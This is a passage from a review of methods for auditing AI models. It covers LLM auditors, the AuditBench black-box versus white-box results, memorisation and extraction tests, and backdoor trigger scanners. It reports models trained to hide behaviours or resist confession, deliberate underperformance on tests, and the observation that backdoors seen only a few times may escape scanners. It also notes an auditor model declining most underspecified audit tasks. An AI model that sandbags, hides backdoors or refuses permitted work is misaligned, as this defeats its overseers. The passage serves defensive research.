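Astra could read small networks without tools, but once the networks had 3,457 weights, its results varied widely between attempts. In one run it missed the combined effect of values 5 and 8, and in another it overestimated the effect by a factor of 2.4. Its replies show that it made these errors because it worked out how the network behaves near one average patient and assumed that the same pattern held everywhere. It did this because it could not carry out all the calculations it had planned.

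With a calculator, Astra found the relationship in all 39 runs and reported none in 21 runs on networks that had no relationship to find. The formulas were about as accurate when Astra had only the predictions as when it also had the weights. The researchers conclude that the ability to compute mattered, not access to the weights.

They also checked whether Astra did more than recognise patterns in the numbers when it read networks without tools. They took two networks with 105 weights, reordered the hidden units and flipped the signs of half of those units, which leaves the function unchanged. In each network, Astra found the same relationships as before, with almost the same strengths. They went from 2.35 to 2.44 in one network and from 1.72 to 1.71 in the other. Astra was therefore working out what small networks compute, within the limits of its arithmetic.

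A test on another network was closer to a real audit. The network's training data was missing some deaths among women farmers over 65, as if those patients had gone home to die and nobody had recorded it. With the calculator, Astra identified this group in all six attempts, including three without the weights. In six attempts on an unbiased network, it raised one false alarm, in a run where it had the weights. A short script that used only predictions also found the bias, although it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65.

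The wording of the instructions also mattered. With a one-sentence instruction and no tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that asked it to audit or repair a network, usually because the question had no unique answer. With a longer instruction to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue, it declined none. Counting those refusals as failures to find the bias would have badly underestimated what Astra could do.

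Astra did worst at repair, the only task that needs the weights. When the researchers told it which group was affected, it removed much of the bias but also changed other patients' predictions or broke some of the rules for the edit.

### A blinded test on real patient data

The simulated networks were simple, so *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) also tested harder models. Liu and Yang trained eight models of four kinds, including neural networks and decision trees, on records from the International Stroke Trial. They then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy, which gave 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones. A flaw could be a group of patients whose predicted risk was too low, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. Astra audited each model three times using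 only its predictions, without knowing which models were flawed.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, with three runs on each of 24 models. The three runs on each model always agreed, so Astra in effect found the flaw in 23 of the 24 models. The model it failed on had the smallest reversed effect. A script found all 24 flaws, but its designers knew which kinds of flaw to look for. Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, so the test doesn't show how well Astra would do with a flaw nobody had described.

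The false alarms are more worrying. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. Across all the models, 60% of the reports that could be checked failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but tiny, such as a small step in a decision-tree model, whose predictions consist entirely of steps. About 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model at all. When Astra found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first, so the reports were more useful than these figures suggest. But the first item wasn't necessarily a planted flaw, because Astra also listed problems in most runs on clean models.

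This follow-up offers very little evidence about the value of weights. Liu and Yang provided them for only two networks, neither of which had a planted flaw to find, and Astra's formulas explained about as much of the variation in predictions with the weights (95.1%) as without them (94.7%).

### Do weights really add so little?

The clinical results don't carry over to language models, because a small network's inputs are easy to search. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, and trying ten values of each input in every pair takes 19,000 predictions, which a computer can make almost instantly. The planted relationships were also smooth or applied to many patients, so a coarse search would find them. This search could miss an effect that required an exact combination of ten inputs, and a trigger phrase for a language model is much more like such an effect.

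None of the behaviours in *AuditBench* depends on a secret phrase. Some show up in ordinary conversation, while others need a particular subject or type of user, which an auditor might try by chance. Lamerton and Roger's models with hidden loyalties are a better test of what prompting misses, and their black-box auditors found nothing without a strong hint. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game run by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests. The case for examining a model's internals is strongest for behaviours that prompting misses, and *AuditBench* mostly leaves these out.

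Planted behaviours may still differ from those that models pick up by themselves. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an agent to search models' answers to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

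The researchers used these experiments to set Claude Opus 4.8 a prediction task: read a conversation and estimate whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. Their outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt being edited, but hardly ever connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

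This test is about explaining behaviour, since the odd answer was already in the conversation. The test also excluded steering and other changes to the activations, because these come close to running the experiment whose result the auditor is supposed to predict. A tool that failed this test could still help an auditor discover a behaviour that no conversation has shown.

The result makes it harder to blame the negative findings on weak auditors. The agent in *AuditBench* ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Cywiński's auditors were smaller still. A more capable auditor might make better use of a long, noisy list of features, but it would probably write better prompts too, so the gap between the two kinds of access need not shrink. Karvonen and colleagues got the same negative result with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Opus. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the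 prompts and settings for each tool didn't help either.

The quality of the tools is a more serious objection. In *AuditBench*, the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle each examined a single layer while the model processed 50 general prompts. The choice of layer had made a great difference in Fraser-Taliente's experiments with the natural language autoencoder, a tool *AuditBench* did not include. None of the white-box tools in *AuditBench* compared the model with its base. Minder and colleagues made that comparison, and their agent did far better than agents that had only outputs. Their models had very narrow training, but so did those in *AuditBench*. The *AuditBench* figures are therefore a poor estimate of what an auditor with a trusted base model can learn from the internals.

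White-box access doesn't always give better results when auditors compare a model with its base. Bulut's comparison of output probabilities worked on adapters where the page of weight changes had failed.

Whether examining the internals is worth the effort may also depend on whether the model will explain itself. *Pando* (2026) tested this with 720 models, each trained to make decisions by a small set of branching rules over ten labelled facts. Some gave faithful explanations of their decisions, some gave false ones, and some gave none. When the explanations were faithful, prompting the model predicted its decisions at least as well as every white-box method, as expected, since a truthful model can report its rule. The study also found that most white-box methods fail despite their access to the internals, so a model's refusal to explain itself doesn't guarantee that they will work.

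The LessWrong discussion of *AuditBench* largely concerned how far to generalise from results like these. The training against confession had targeted prompting attacks, so one commenter expected it to hurt black-box tools more than white-box ones. When it hurt both, the commenter called this a "meaningful negative update" on using interpretability to audit models, and criticised the paper for understating how surprising the result was. The commenter still thought interpretability would probably help to detect a model with coherent harmful goals, but knew of no strong evidence for this.

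Another commenter agreed about the current tools but objected to applying the conclusion to all white-box methods, because researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible. That seems right, given how much better Minder's agent did with a comparison that *AuditBench* never tried. But the same commenter also saw the result as a reason against further work of this kind, since a fair amount of effort had produced little. An auditor today has to choose from existing tools, and the best of those on *AuditBench* generate many varied prompts without using the model's internals.

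## How does data extraction test what a model has memorised?

Planted behaviours have limited value as known answers because they may differ from those a model picks up by itself. Memorised text avoids this problem because large language models memorise some of their training data without anyone intending it. Whether a passage was in that data is also a question of fact.

An auditor can check whether a fully open model, such as OLMo 2, trained on a certain paragraph by searching its published training data. For most open-weight models, auditors know less about the training data, but often enough to identify some of the texts in it. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. Auditors can also rule out any text written after a model's training ended.

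Researchers can measure how often an extraction method raises a false alarm on text the model never saw, but not how many memorised passages it misses, because nobody has a list of the passages a model memorised. The training data can't serve as that list, since a passage can be in it without the model having memorised it.

A model has memorised a passage if it gives the passage a higher probability than its general ability to predict text can explain. Extracting the passage means getting the model to output it, and a model can memorise text that nobody ever extracts.

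### The probability of a passage

Researchers usually take 100 tokens from a document, give the model the first 50 (the prefix), and ask how likely it is to continue with the other 50. As for any specific text, the answer is the product of the token probabilities:

p(x₁ … x₅₀ | prefix) = p(x₁ | prefix) × p(x₂ | prefix, x₁) × … × p(x₅₀ | prefix, x₁ … x₄₉)

An auditor with the weights can get all 50 factors from a single run, because the model scores every position in a text it receives. If they only have a chat window, they have to send the prefix repeatedly and count how many replies reproduce the memorised text.

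| If every token has a probability of | the 50-token continuation has a probability of | and an even chance of seeing it once takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 1 attempt |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | about 134 attempts |
| 0.87 | 0.1% | about 730 attempts |
| 0.3 | 7 × 10^-27 | about 10^26 attempts |

At a thousand attempts a second, generating the passage in the last row would take more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. An auditor who relied on sampling could not distinguish it from a passage the model would never write. With the weights, an auditor can calculate this passage's probability as quickly as that of any other.

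The result also depends on how the software picks tokens. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of continuing one passage exactly. But when the software always took the most likely token, the model wrote a slightly different version, so the usual single test would have counted the passage as a failure. Most of the experiments below instead assume that the software draws from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Under this rule, a passage has a probability of zero if any of its tokens falls outside the top 40.

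### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated these probabilities for 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping tests for the 270,870 characters of *The Great Gatsby*. The overlap is useful because a model may continue a passage well from one starting point and badly from another, and outsiders usually don't know how the developer split the text for training.

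The researchers counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. By this standard, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely. When prompted with only the first few words of the Harry Potter book's first chapter, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

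A model that reproduces 300 pages has clearly memorised them, but guessing is harder to rule out for passages the model is much less likely to produce. The 0.1% threshold was a deliberately cautious choice, not a measurement of how probable a passage can be when the model has never seen it. Researchers need that measurement to find where guessing ends.

### Copies that prove nothing

A model can reproduce its training data without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* with a deliberately flawed test. They gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B a passage and asked it to repeat the passage word for word. It did so for 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, but also for 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after its training data ended, because it was copying the prompt.

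A published test for memorisation can also give a positive result for text that wasn't in the model's training data. The procedure searches for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes a model write a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the string is shorter than the sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues adjusted the procedure's test for success and applied it to Llama 2 13B. It worked on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". It also worked on something that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training. The search had put several of Brunson's own words into the prompt, which the procedure allows. Llama may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this procedure can't show that it did.

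Short matches cause a similar problem. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned three leading models and reported that the models could then reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts every run of five or more matching words. Each prompt was a plot summary about half as long as the excerpt it described, and the models answered each prompt 100 times. A book divided into 300 excerpts would produce 30,000 answers, roughly 100 times as much text as the book. In that much text, a phrase like "two cups on the table" can match by coincidence, or because the summary mentioned two cups.

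Researchers normally require a matching run of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as evidence of memorisation. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues also found matching runs of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine. Nobody ran the same procedure on books that the models had never seen, so it is unclear how much of the reported 85–90% is memorised.

A control passage has to resemble the candidate passage in everything that could affect its probability, such as source, format and length, but the model must never have seen the control or anything very close to it. The auditor has to give the model the same kind of prompt for both passages and score them in the same way.

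### A threshold from 999 controls

With enough controls, an auditor can decide in advance how many false alarms to accept. Suppose the auditor has 999 control passages and is willing to flag 1% of unseen text by mistake. If N is the number of controls, α is the target false positive rate and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, the auditor calculates

K = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋ = ⌊0.01 × 1,000⌋ = 10

and uses the tenth-highest control score as the threshold. A candidate passage counts as memorised only if its score is higher than that. A tie isn't enough.

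If the candidate was not in the training data and the auditor picked it in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000 scores, assuming no ties. It exceeds the tenth-highest control score only if it ranks in the top ten, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The scores don't need to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Statisticians call this a conformal test.

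The auditor can also calculate a p-value for each candidate:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

The candidate passes at the 1% level if at most nine controls score at least as high as it does, because nine gives a p of 10/1,000 and ten gives 1.1%.

The test needs no special rule for the repeat-after-me prompt. The prompt raises the controls' scores as much as the candidates' scores, so the threshold rises too and hardly any candidates pass.

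The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 999 controls, the lowest possible false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, so an auditor who aims for 0.05% will never flag anything. The false positive rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn, so one particular set can give a threshold that is too lenient. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the real rate would be between 0.03% and 0.20% for 95% of such sets.

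An auditor who tests many passages should expect some false alarms, because the 1% false-alarm rate applies to each passage separately. Testing a thousand passages that were not in the training data would produce about ten. With the simplest correction for multiple tests, the auditor would need about five million controls to test 5,000 passages and keep the chance of any false alarm to 0.1%.

This method depends on how well the controls match the candidates. If the controls are naturally harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold will be too low and the auditor will flag too many candidates. If some controls contain text the model saw in training, the threshold will usually be too high and the auditor will miss memorised text.

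### Ten tokens and fifty tokens

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tried the test on OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages that were in the training data, from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model a 50-token prefix from each and had it generate the most likely continuation.

| Length of continuation | Exact copies of training text | False positive rate, from the controls | False positives as a share of apparent extractions |
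|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

If the researchers had tested only training passages, they might have reported that the model had memorised 7.54% of the 10-token continuations. A model that is good at predicting Wikipedia would be expected to produce about a quarter of those copies without memorising them, but the comparison doesn't identify which ones. The 5% for the longer continuations is too high because it comes from a single control that turned out to contain older text.

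They then replaced the yes-or-no result with exact probabilities and set the false positive rate at 0.1%. A 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, because the model could predict some unseen 10-token continuations almost perfectly. A 50-token continuation needed a probability of only about 1 in 110,000. Subtracting the false positive rate left a memorised share of 1.06% for the short continuations and 2.64% for the long ones. The longer test produces far fewer exact copies but better evidence of memorisation.

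Some controls from dated sources still contained older text, because Wikipedia editors reuse it. A manual check found 12 such controls out of 5,000, and ten of the 12 had very high scores. Removing all 12 raised the measured memorisation rate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%, so an auditor who relies on the dates alone can miss most of the memorisation the test could detect.

Bigger models memorised more. With a slightly different sampling rule and a false positive rate of 1%, the measured share memorised was 7.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and 11.4% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

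### Memorised passages that nobody could sample

The conformal test applies to passages drawn from a large population, such as Wikipedia. To measure how much of a single book a model has memorised, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired a book from Books3 with a later book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. The most probable passage in the later book showed how well the model could predict this author's writing without having seen the text. They rounded that passage's probability up to the next power of ten and used the result as the threshold.

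First they had to remove quotations. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in Llama's training data. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Book in the training data | Later book used as control | Threshold | Share of the book memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^-21 | 68.5% |
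| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^-27 | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^-24 | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^-24 | Almost none |

These thresholds are very low because they apply to the combined probability of 50 tokens, and they correspond to an average of between about 0.29 and 0.38 per token. Even a very good model will fail to guess many of the words in a new novel, and each failure lowers the probability of the whole passage. A passage with a probability of 0.3 per token, like the one in the last row of the first table, would count as memorised in *The Hunger Games* but not in *The Da Vinci Code*.

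This method doesn't give a false positive rate, and a single control book is a weak basis for a threshold because another novel by the same author might contain a more predictable passage. But most of the result would hold even with a fairly large error in the thresholds. Making each threshold 100,000 times higher reduces the memorised share from 68.5% to 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code* and from 53.3% to 46.4% for *The Hunger Games*.

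An auditor who could only sample the model's outputs would miss most of the memorised text. If the model has a 10^-21 probability of generating a passage, the auditor would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, the auditor could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, but not another 56% that the model has also memorised.

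Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for passages that clear the threshold and that a realistic number of attempts would also reproduce. Those passages matter to someone worried about a model leaking medical records, while an auditor who wants to know what a model trained on can use every memorised passage, extractable or not. Finding these passages is one of the clearer advantages of having a model's weights, although the auditor uses the weights only to calculate output probabilities, without interpreting anything inside the model. A hosted service that returned the probability of any text the auditor chose would do just as well.

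### Copies with small changes

The percentages in the table above are for exact copies only. A model that changes a comma has still reproduced the passage for most purposes, so exact matching underestimates memorisation. In the *Great Gatsby* example, three versions identical or nearly identical to the original passage had probabilities of 14.8%, 14.3% and 6.7%. The chance of getting one of them is about 36%, or two and a half times the chance of an exact copy.

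Adding up the probabilities of every acceptable version isn't practical, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens out of 50. Sampling is also slow, since a reliable estimate for a passage with a probability of 0.1% takes around 100,000 samples.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues use a version of beam search, which extends the prefix one token at a time. At each step, the program tries the 40 most likely next tokens for each partial continuation it has kept, then discards all but the 20 most probable results. At the final step it keeps everything, which leaves as many as 800 complete continuations with exact probabilities. The program then adds up the probabilities of those that differ from the original by no more than, say, five edits. The total is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces such a close match, since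 the search will have dropped some acceptable versions. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the bound was 89% of an estimate based on 10,000 samples, and it took about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

At the 0.1% threshold, Cooper and colleagues could extract 1.42% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B when they counted only exact copies, and 2.57% when they allowed small changes. For some passages, the probability of extraction rose from zero to more than 85%, so an auditor who looked only for exact copies would have missed that the model had memorised them.

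Beam search can also produce text that random sampling would almost never produce. In the first-principles experiments, it recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly and 17.1% with small changes. Part of this (1.8% and 2.3% of the book, respectively) was too improbable to appear in 100,000 samples.

### When nothing comes out

If a passage doesn't meet the threshold, the auditor learns very little about whether the model trained on it. The model may have seen the passage once and retained almost nothing specific, or another prompt might have extracted it.

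Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, show that repetition strongly affects whether data can be extracted. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data of small models, each between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the text that preceded each value and checked whether the output contained it. When a value had appeared ten times, Llama 3.2 1B produced it in 64% of cases and Gemma 2 2B in 88%, but Gemma 3 1B almost never did and needed 50 repetitions to reach 62%. An extraction test on Gemma 3 1B could therefore miss data that appeared ten times in its fine-tuning set.

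Different addresses appeared at different frequencies in that experiment, so the researchers repeated it on Gemma 2 2B with the same 50 addresses at every frequency. The extraction rate rose from zero after one appearance to 36% after five and 90% after ten. The zero rate after one appearance means that the model wasn't just guessing addresses from names in the text.

A developer can also leave much less to extract by using differentially private training, which limits the effect of each example on the weights and adds random noise. With this training, Noor and colleagues extracted none of the planted values in 9,600 tests, even after 50 repetitions. But the training also lowered Llama's accuracy, from 79% to 47% on a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another.

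Signs of memorisation were poor predictors of which values would leak. Among values that had all been in the training data, a score based on how well the model predicted each one distinguished those that were extracted from those that were not with an AUROC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. A more sophisticated membership test, designed to detect whether an example was in the training data, had an AUROC of only 0.54 on this task, although in separate experiments it distinguished training examples from unseen ones with an AUROC above 0.96 on several models. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular phone number can leak therefore has to try to extract it.

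### Can a model complete text it never saw?

Some researchers doubt that even successful extraction is reliable evidence of memorisation. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues raise this objection in their 2025 paper *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on*. If a model can do that, a perfect copy doesn't prove that the text was in its training data.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that some examples behind this objection are text the models had seen in a slightly different form. A famous passage from the US Constitution, for instance, exists in many copies with different punctuation and line breaks. Deleting exact matches to one version from the training data leaves the others, so a model that completes the passage has still memorised it. They also argue that the failure of one extraction procedure doesn't discredit another whose threshold comes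 from matched controls.

The reply is convincing about memorisation, but it relies partly on Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues counting a passage as training data if the training set contained anything close enough to it. It doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether a developer used a particular file, because extraction shows that a model was trained on the words but usually not which source they came from. If a model reproduces a page of *Harry Potter*, the text might have come from Books3, another pirated copy or fans quoting it online.

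### Recovering fine-tuning data

Data from later training, such as example conversations and reinforcement learning problems, has much more to do with a model's behaviour than a memorised novel, which reveals little about how the model will treat its users. Such data helped both Egler and colleagues' agent and the auditors in Anthropic's hidden-objective game, and a downloaded model may reproduce some of it.

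In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B a raw prompt containing only the end-of-text marker and the marker that opens a user's turn. Chat markers normally enter training only in the later stages. The model continued the prompt with questions and answers that resembled its fine-tuning data. The researchers collected a million of these and looked for the closest match to each among the 939,000 examples in the published fine-tuning set.

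String matching, which compares characters, found almost no matches between the model's outputs and its training data. In one case, the model wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same wording, correct answer and explanation as a training example, but with different wrong options. The pair scored 0.70 on a standard measure of string similarity, well below the usual cutoff of 0.9. Barbero and colleagues therefore used an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. On this measure the pair scored 0.986. They estimate that string matching misses at least nine tenths of the training data that can be recovered when texts with similar meanings count as matches.

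Extraction also produced exact copies of training data, including some from reinforcement learning. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards a model for its answers and doesn't directly teach it to predict the questions. The model Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced one of its training problems word for word, and the probability of some training problems rose from 10^-11 before reinforcement learning to 10^-5 afterwards. Comparing the model before and after training is a kind of control, but the model may have become more familiar with this type of problem rather than memorising these particular ones.

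By the standard of Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, the looser matches are weaker evidence. Barbero and colleagues chose their similarity threshold of 0.95 by reading examples, and did not measure how close the model's questions come to comparable ones it never saw. A newly invented arithmetic problem may well closely resemble one of the 939,000 training examples. They also fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 of the extracted examples. It did roughly as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the real data, but was worse at following instructions (50% against 66%). This shows that the extracted data is useful, but good imitations of the training data could have been useful too.

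The same method can be used on a model whose training data is secret, but nobody can check the result against the data. When the researchers prompted Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with its own marker for the user's turn, it wrote a question from a programmer having trouble with Python's "zip" function. The question may be a training example or something the model made up in the same style. Either way, it suggests what to test and gives an auditor some idea of what the later training was about, as activation differences can for narrowly fine-tuned models.

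In *Approximating language model training data from weights* (2025), Morris, Yin and colleagues try to find documents similar to a model's training data, which is a looser goal than extracting the data itself. An auditor could use these documents to learn what kind of text shaped the model. But they can't show whether any particular document was in the training data, so they don't provide the yes-or-no answer that makes extraction useful for checking a method.

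### From leaked examples to a backdoor trigger

An attacker who plants a backdoor by data poisoning has to put the trigger into the training examples. If the model memorises and reproduces some of those examples, its output may reveal the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner based on this idea (*Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner first tries to extract memorised poisoning examples from the model. It then looks for strings that recur in them and uses the model's output probabilities and attention patterns to rank these as possible triggers. If a model produced a hundred fragments of what looks like training data, and "Quartz ledger:" appeared in 30 of them on subjects unrelated to quartz or accounting, that phrase would be an obvious candidate.

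The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, the result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%. Six other models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which can take many forms. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of these six.

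These results are encouraging because other methods often found what a backdoor does without finding its trigger. The auditor also doesn't need to prove that the model memorised anything, because testing a suspected trigger takes only a few runs.

However, the scanner works only if the model leaks memorised training data. Noor and colleagues' results suggest that a model may leak very little about examples it has seen only a few times, so an attacker could try to repeat the backdoor examples as little as possible. If the scanner finds no trigger, the model may be clean, or it may have learned a backdoor without memorising the examples that taught it.

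## How far can an audit's verdict be trusted?

Suppose an auditor runs Bulut's one-page review on a downloaded model, and the review flags it. The auditor needs to know how likely the model is to have a backdoor. That depends only partly on how often the method catches backdoored models, which was 85% for the main backdoor in the experiment. It also depends on how often the method flags clean models, how common backdoors are among the models under review, and whether this model resembles the ones in the experiment.

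The 85% is one auditor's success rate, with one set of evidence, on behaviours planted in a particular way. Small differences in how a behaviour is planted can change such a rate. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, describes a test of linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes had to detect whether a known backdoor was active. When the poisoned training examples put the backdoor's output immediately after the trigger, the best probe for each backdoor had an average AUROC of 0.998. When the output could appear anywhere after the trigger, the average was 0.865. The learning rate and the share of poisoned examples made almost no difference.

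### What each control rules out

| Control | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Clean models | The auditor flags every model, or every fine-tuned one |
| Shuffled weights | The auditor guesses from the prompt or the architecture |
| Harmless hidden rules | The auditor treats any hidden rule as an attack |
| Removal of the evidence | The verdict doesn't depend on the evidence that the auditor cites |
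| Threshold fixed in advance | The researchers chose the cutoff that gave the best result on their test set |

A clean case is most useful when it matches the bad one in everything except the behaviour. With ordinary clean texts, the TrojAI probes did well even on the input embeddings, before the model had computed anything. They were probably just detecting the last word of the trigger. When the researchers ended the clean texts with that word too, the probes did no better than guessing on the input embeddings and worked well only from about the fourth layer on.

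Shuffling a model's weights destroys the function they compute but keeps the individual values, so an auditor who still answers confidently is guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed this control because it kept naming Pac-Man after the shuffle. *Computation, not weight access* used the reverse check, reordering the hidden units in a way that preserves the function, so the auditor's answer should stay the same.

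Bulut tested whether an auditor would flag harmless rules, using 16 models that renamed a variable or added an innocuous header whenever a trigger appeared. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of them. In four reviews its first finding was about the harmless rule, and it put the probability of a security problem at 10% or less. In the other twelve it may have missed the rule, so those reviews are weaker evidence that it can tell harmless rules from harmful ones.

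When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, Astra stopped flagging the backdoored models. Deleting rows might make any page look different, so Bulut also deleted rows from the pages of clean models, and Astra flagged none of those. The verdict therefore depended on the deleted rows, though the test doesn't show how Astra reasoned from them.

The choice of threshold can greatly affect how many backdoored models an audit catches. One of Bulut's scripts flagged 15 of the 47 backdoored models and none of the 320 clean ones using a threshold fixed before the test. It flagged 40 of the 47 when the threshold was chosen afterwards to match Astra's false positive rate. An auditor has to set the threshold without knowing which models are backdoored, so the first result is the better guide to how the script would do in practice.

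### How many clean models are enough?

Astra flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%, but another 320 would probably have given a slightly different figure. To allow for this, Bulut calculated a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the false positive rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing seven or fewer false alarms:

Σ (k = 0 to 7) C(320, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(320 − k) = 0.05

C(320, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of 320. The solution is p = 4.07%. At that rate, 320 clean models would produce 13 false alarms on average, and seven or fewer would be unlikely. Bulut had decided in advance to accept up to nine false alarms, the largest number that keeps the bound below 5%.

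If there are no false alarms, the sum reduces to (1 − p)^n and the bound is roughly 3/n, which is the rule of three. Astra flagged none of the 27 clean models in the small test on Gemma 3 1B, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 10.5%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

The formula assumes that the test models are independent and come from the population the auditor cares about. Each of the 320 test models had its own random seed and training data, but all learned to write web requests, with the same training settings as the reference models. The bound may not hold for a model fine-tuned for translation or with a different learning rate. Changing the learning rate was enough to cause false alarms in another detector based on weight differences.

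### When bad models are rare

Imagine that an auditor uses a method with 85% detection and 2.2% false alarms on 100,000 models, and that one in 1,000 has a backdoor. The method flags 85 of the 100 bad models and 2,198 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 85 of the 2,283 flagged models are bad, or about 4%. In general, if b is the share of bad models, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate,

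share of flagged models that are bad = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

With the upper bound of 4.07% in place of 2.2%, the answer falls to 2%. The share of bad models matters much more:

| Bad models among those reviewed | Bad among those flagged by one test | Bad among those flagged by two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 60% |
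| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 13% |

The share of backdoored models in test sets is often close to that in the first row. About half of the models in TrojAI had a backdoor, so a flag there was far more likely to be right than it would be on a public download site. Nobody knows the true share on such sites, and one in 1,000 is only an example. An auditor with a specific reason for suspicion, such as an anonymous uploader who makes implausible claims, can reasonably use a row with a higher share.

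The method misses 15 of the 100 bad models, so about one in 6,500 unflagged models is bad, compared with one in 1,000 before the audit. This improvement applies only to the kind of backdoor the method can find.

### A second test

The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a second test with the same rates as the first and unrelated errors. If the auditor rejects only models that both tests flag, 72 of the 85 bad models flagged by the first test are rejected, but only 48 of the 2,198 clean ones. The share of bad models among those rejected rises from 4% to 60%, but the auditor now misses 28 bad models instead of 15.

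Now suppose that the same oddities mislead both tests. The second still flags 2.2% of all clean models, but it flags half of the clean models that the first flagged. As a result, 72 bad models and 1,099 clean ones fail both tests. Only 6% of the models that fail both are bad, so the second test adds little.

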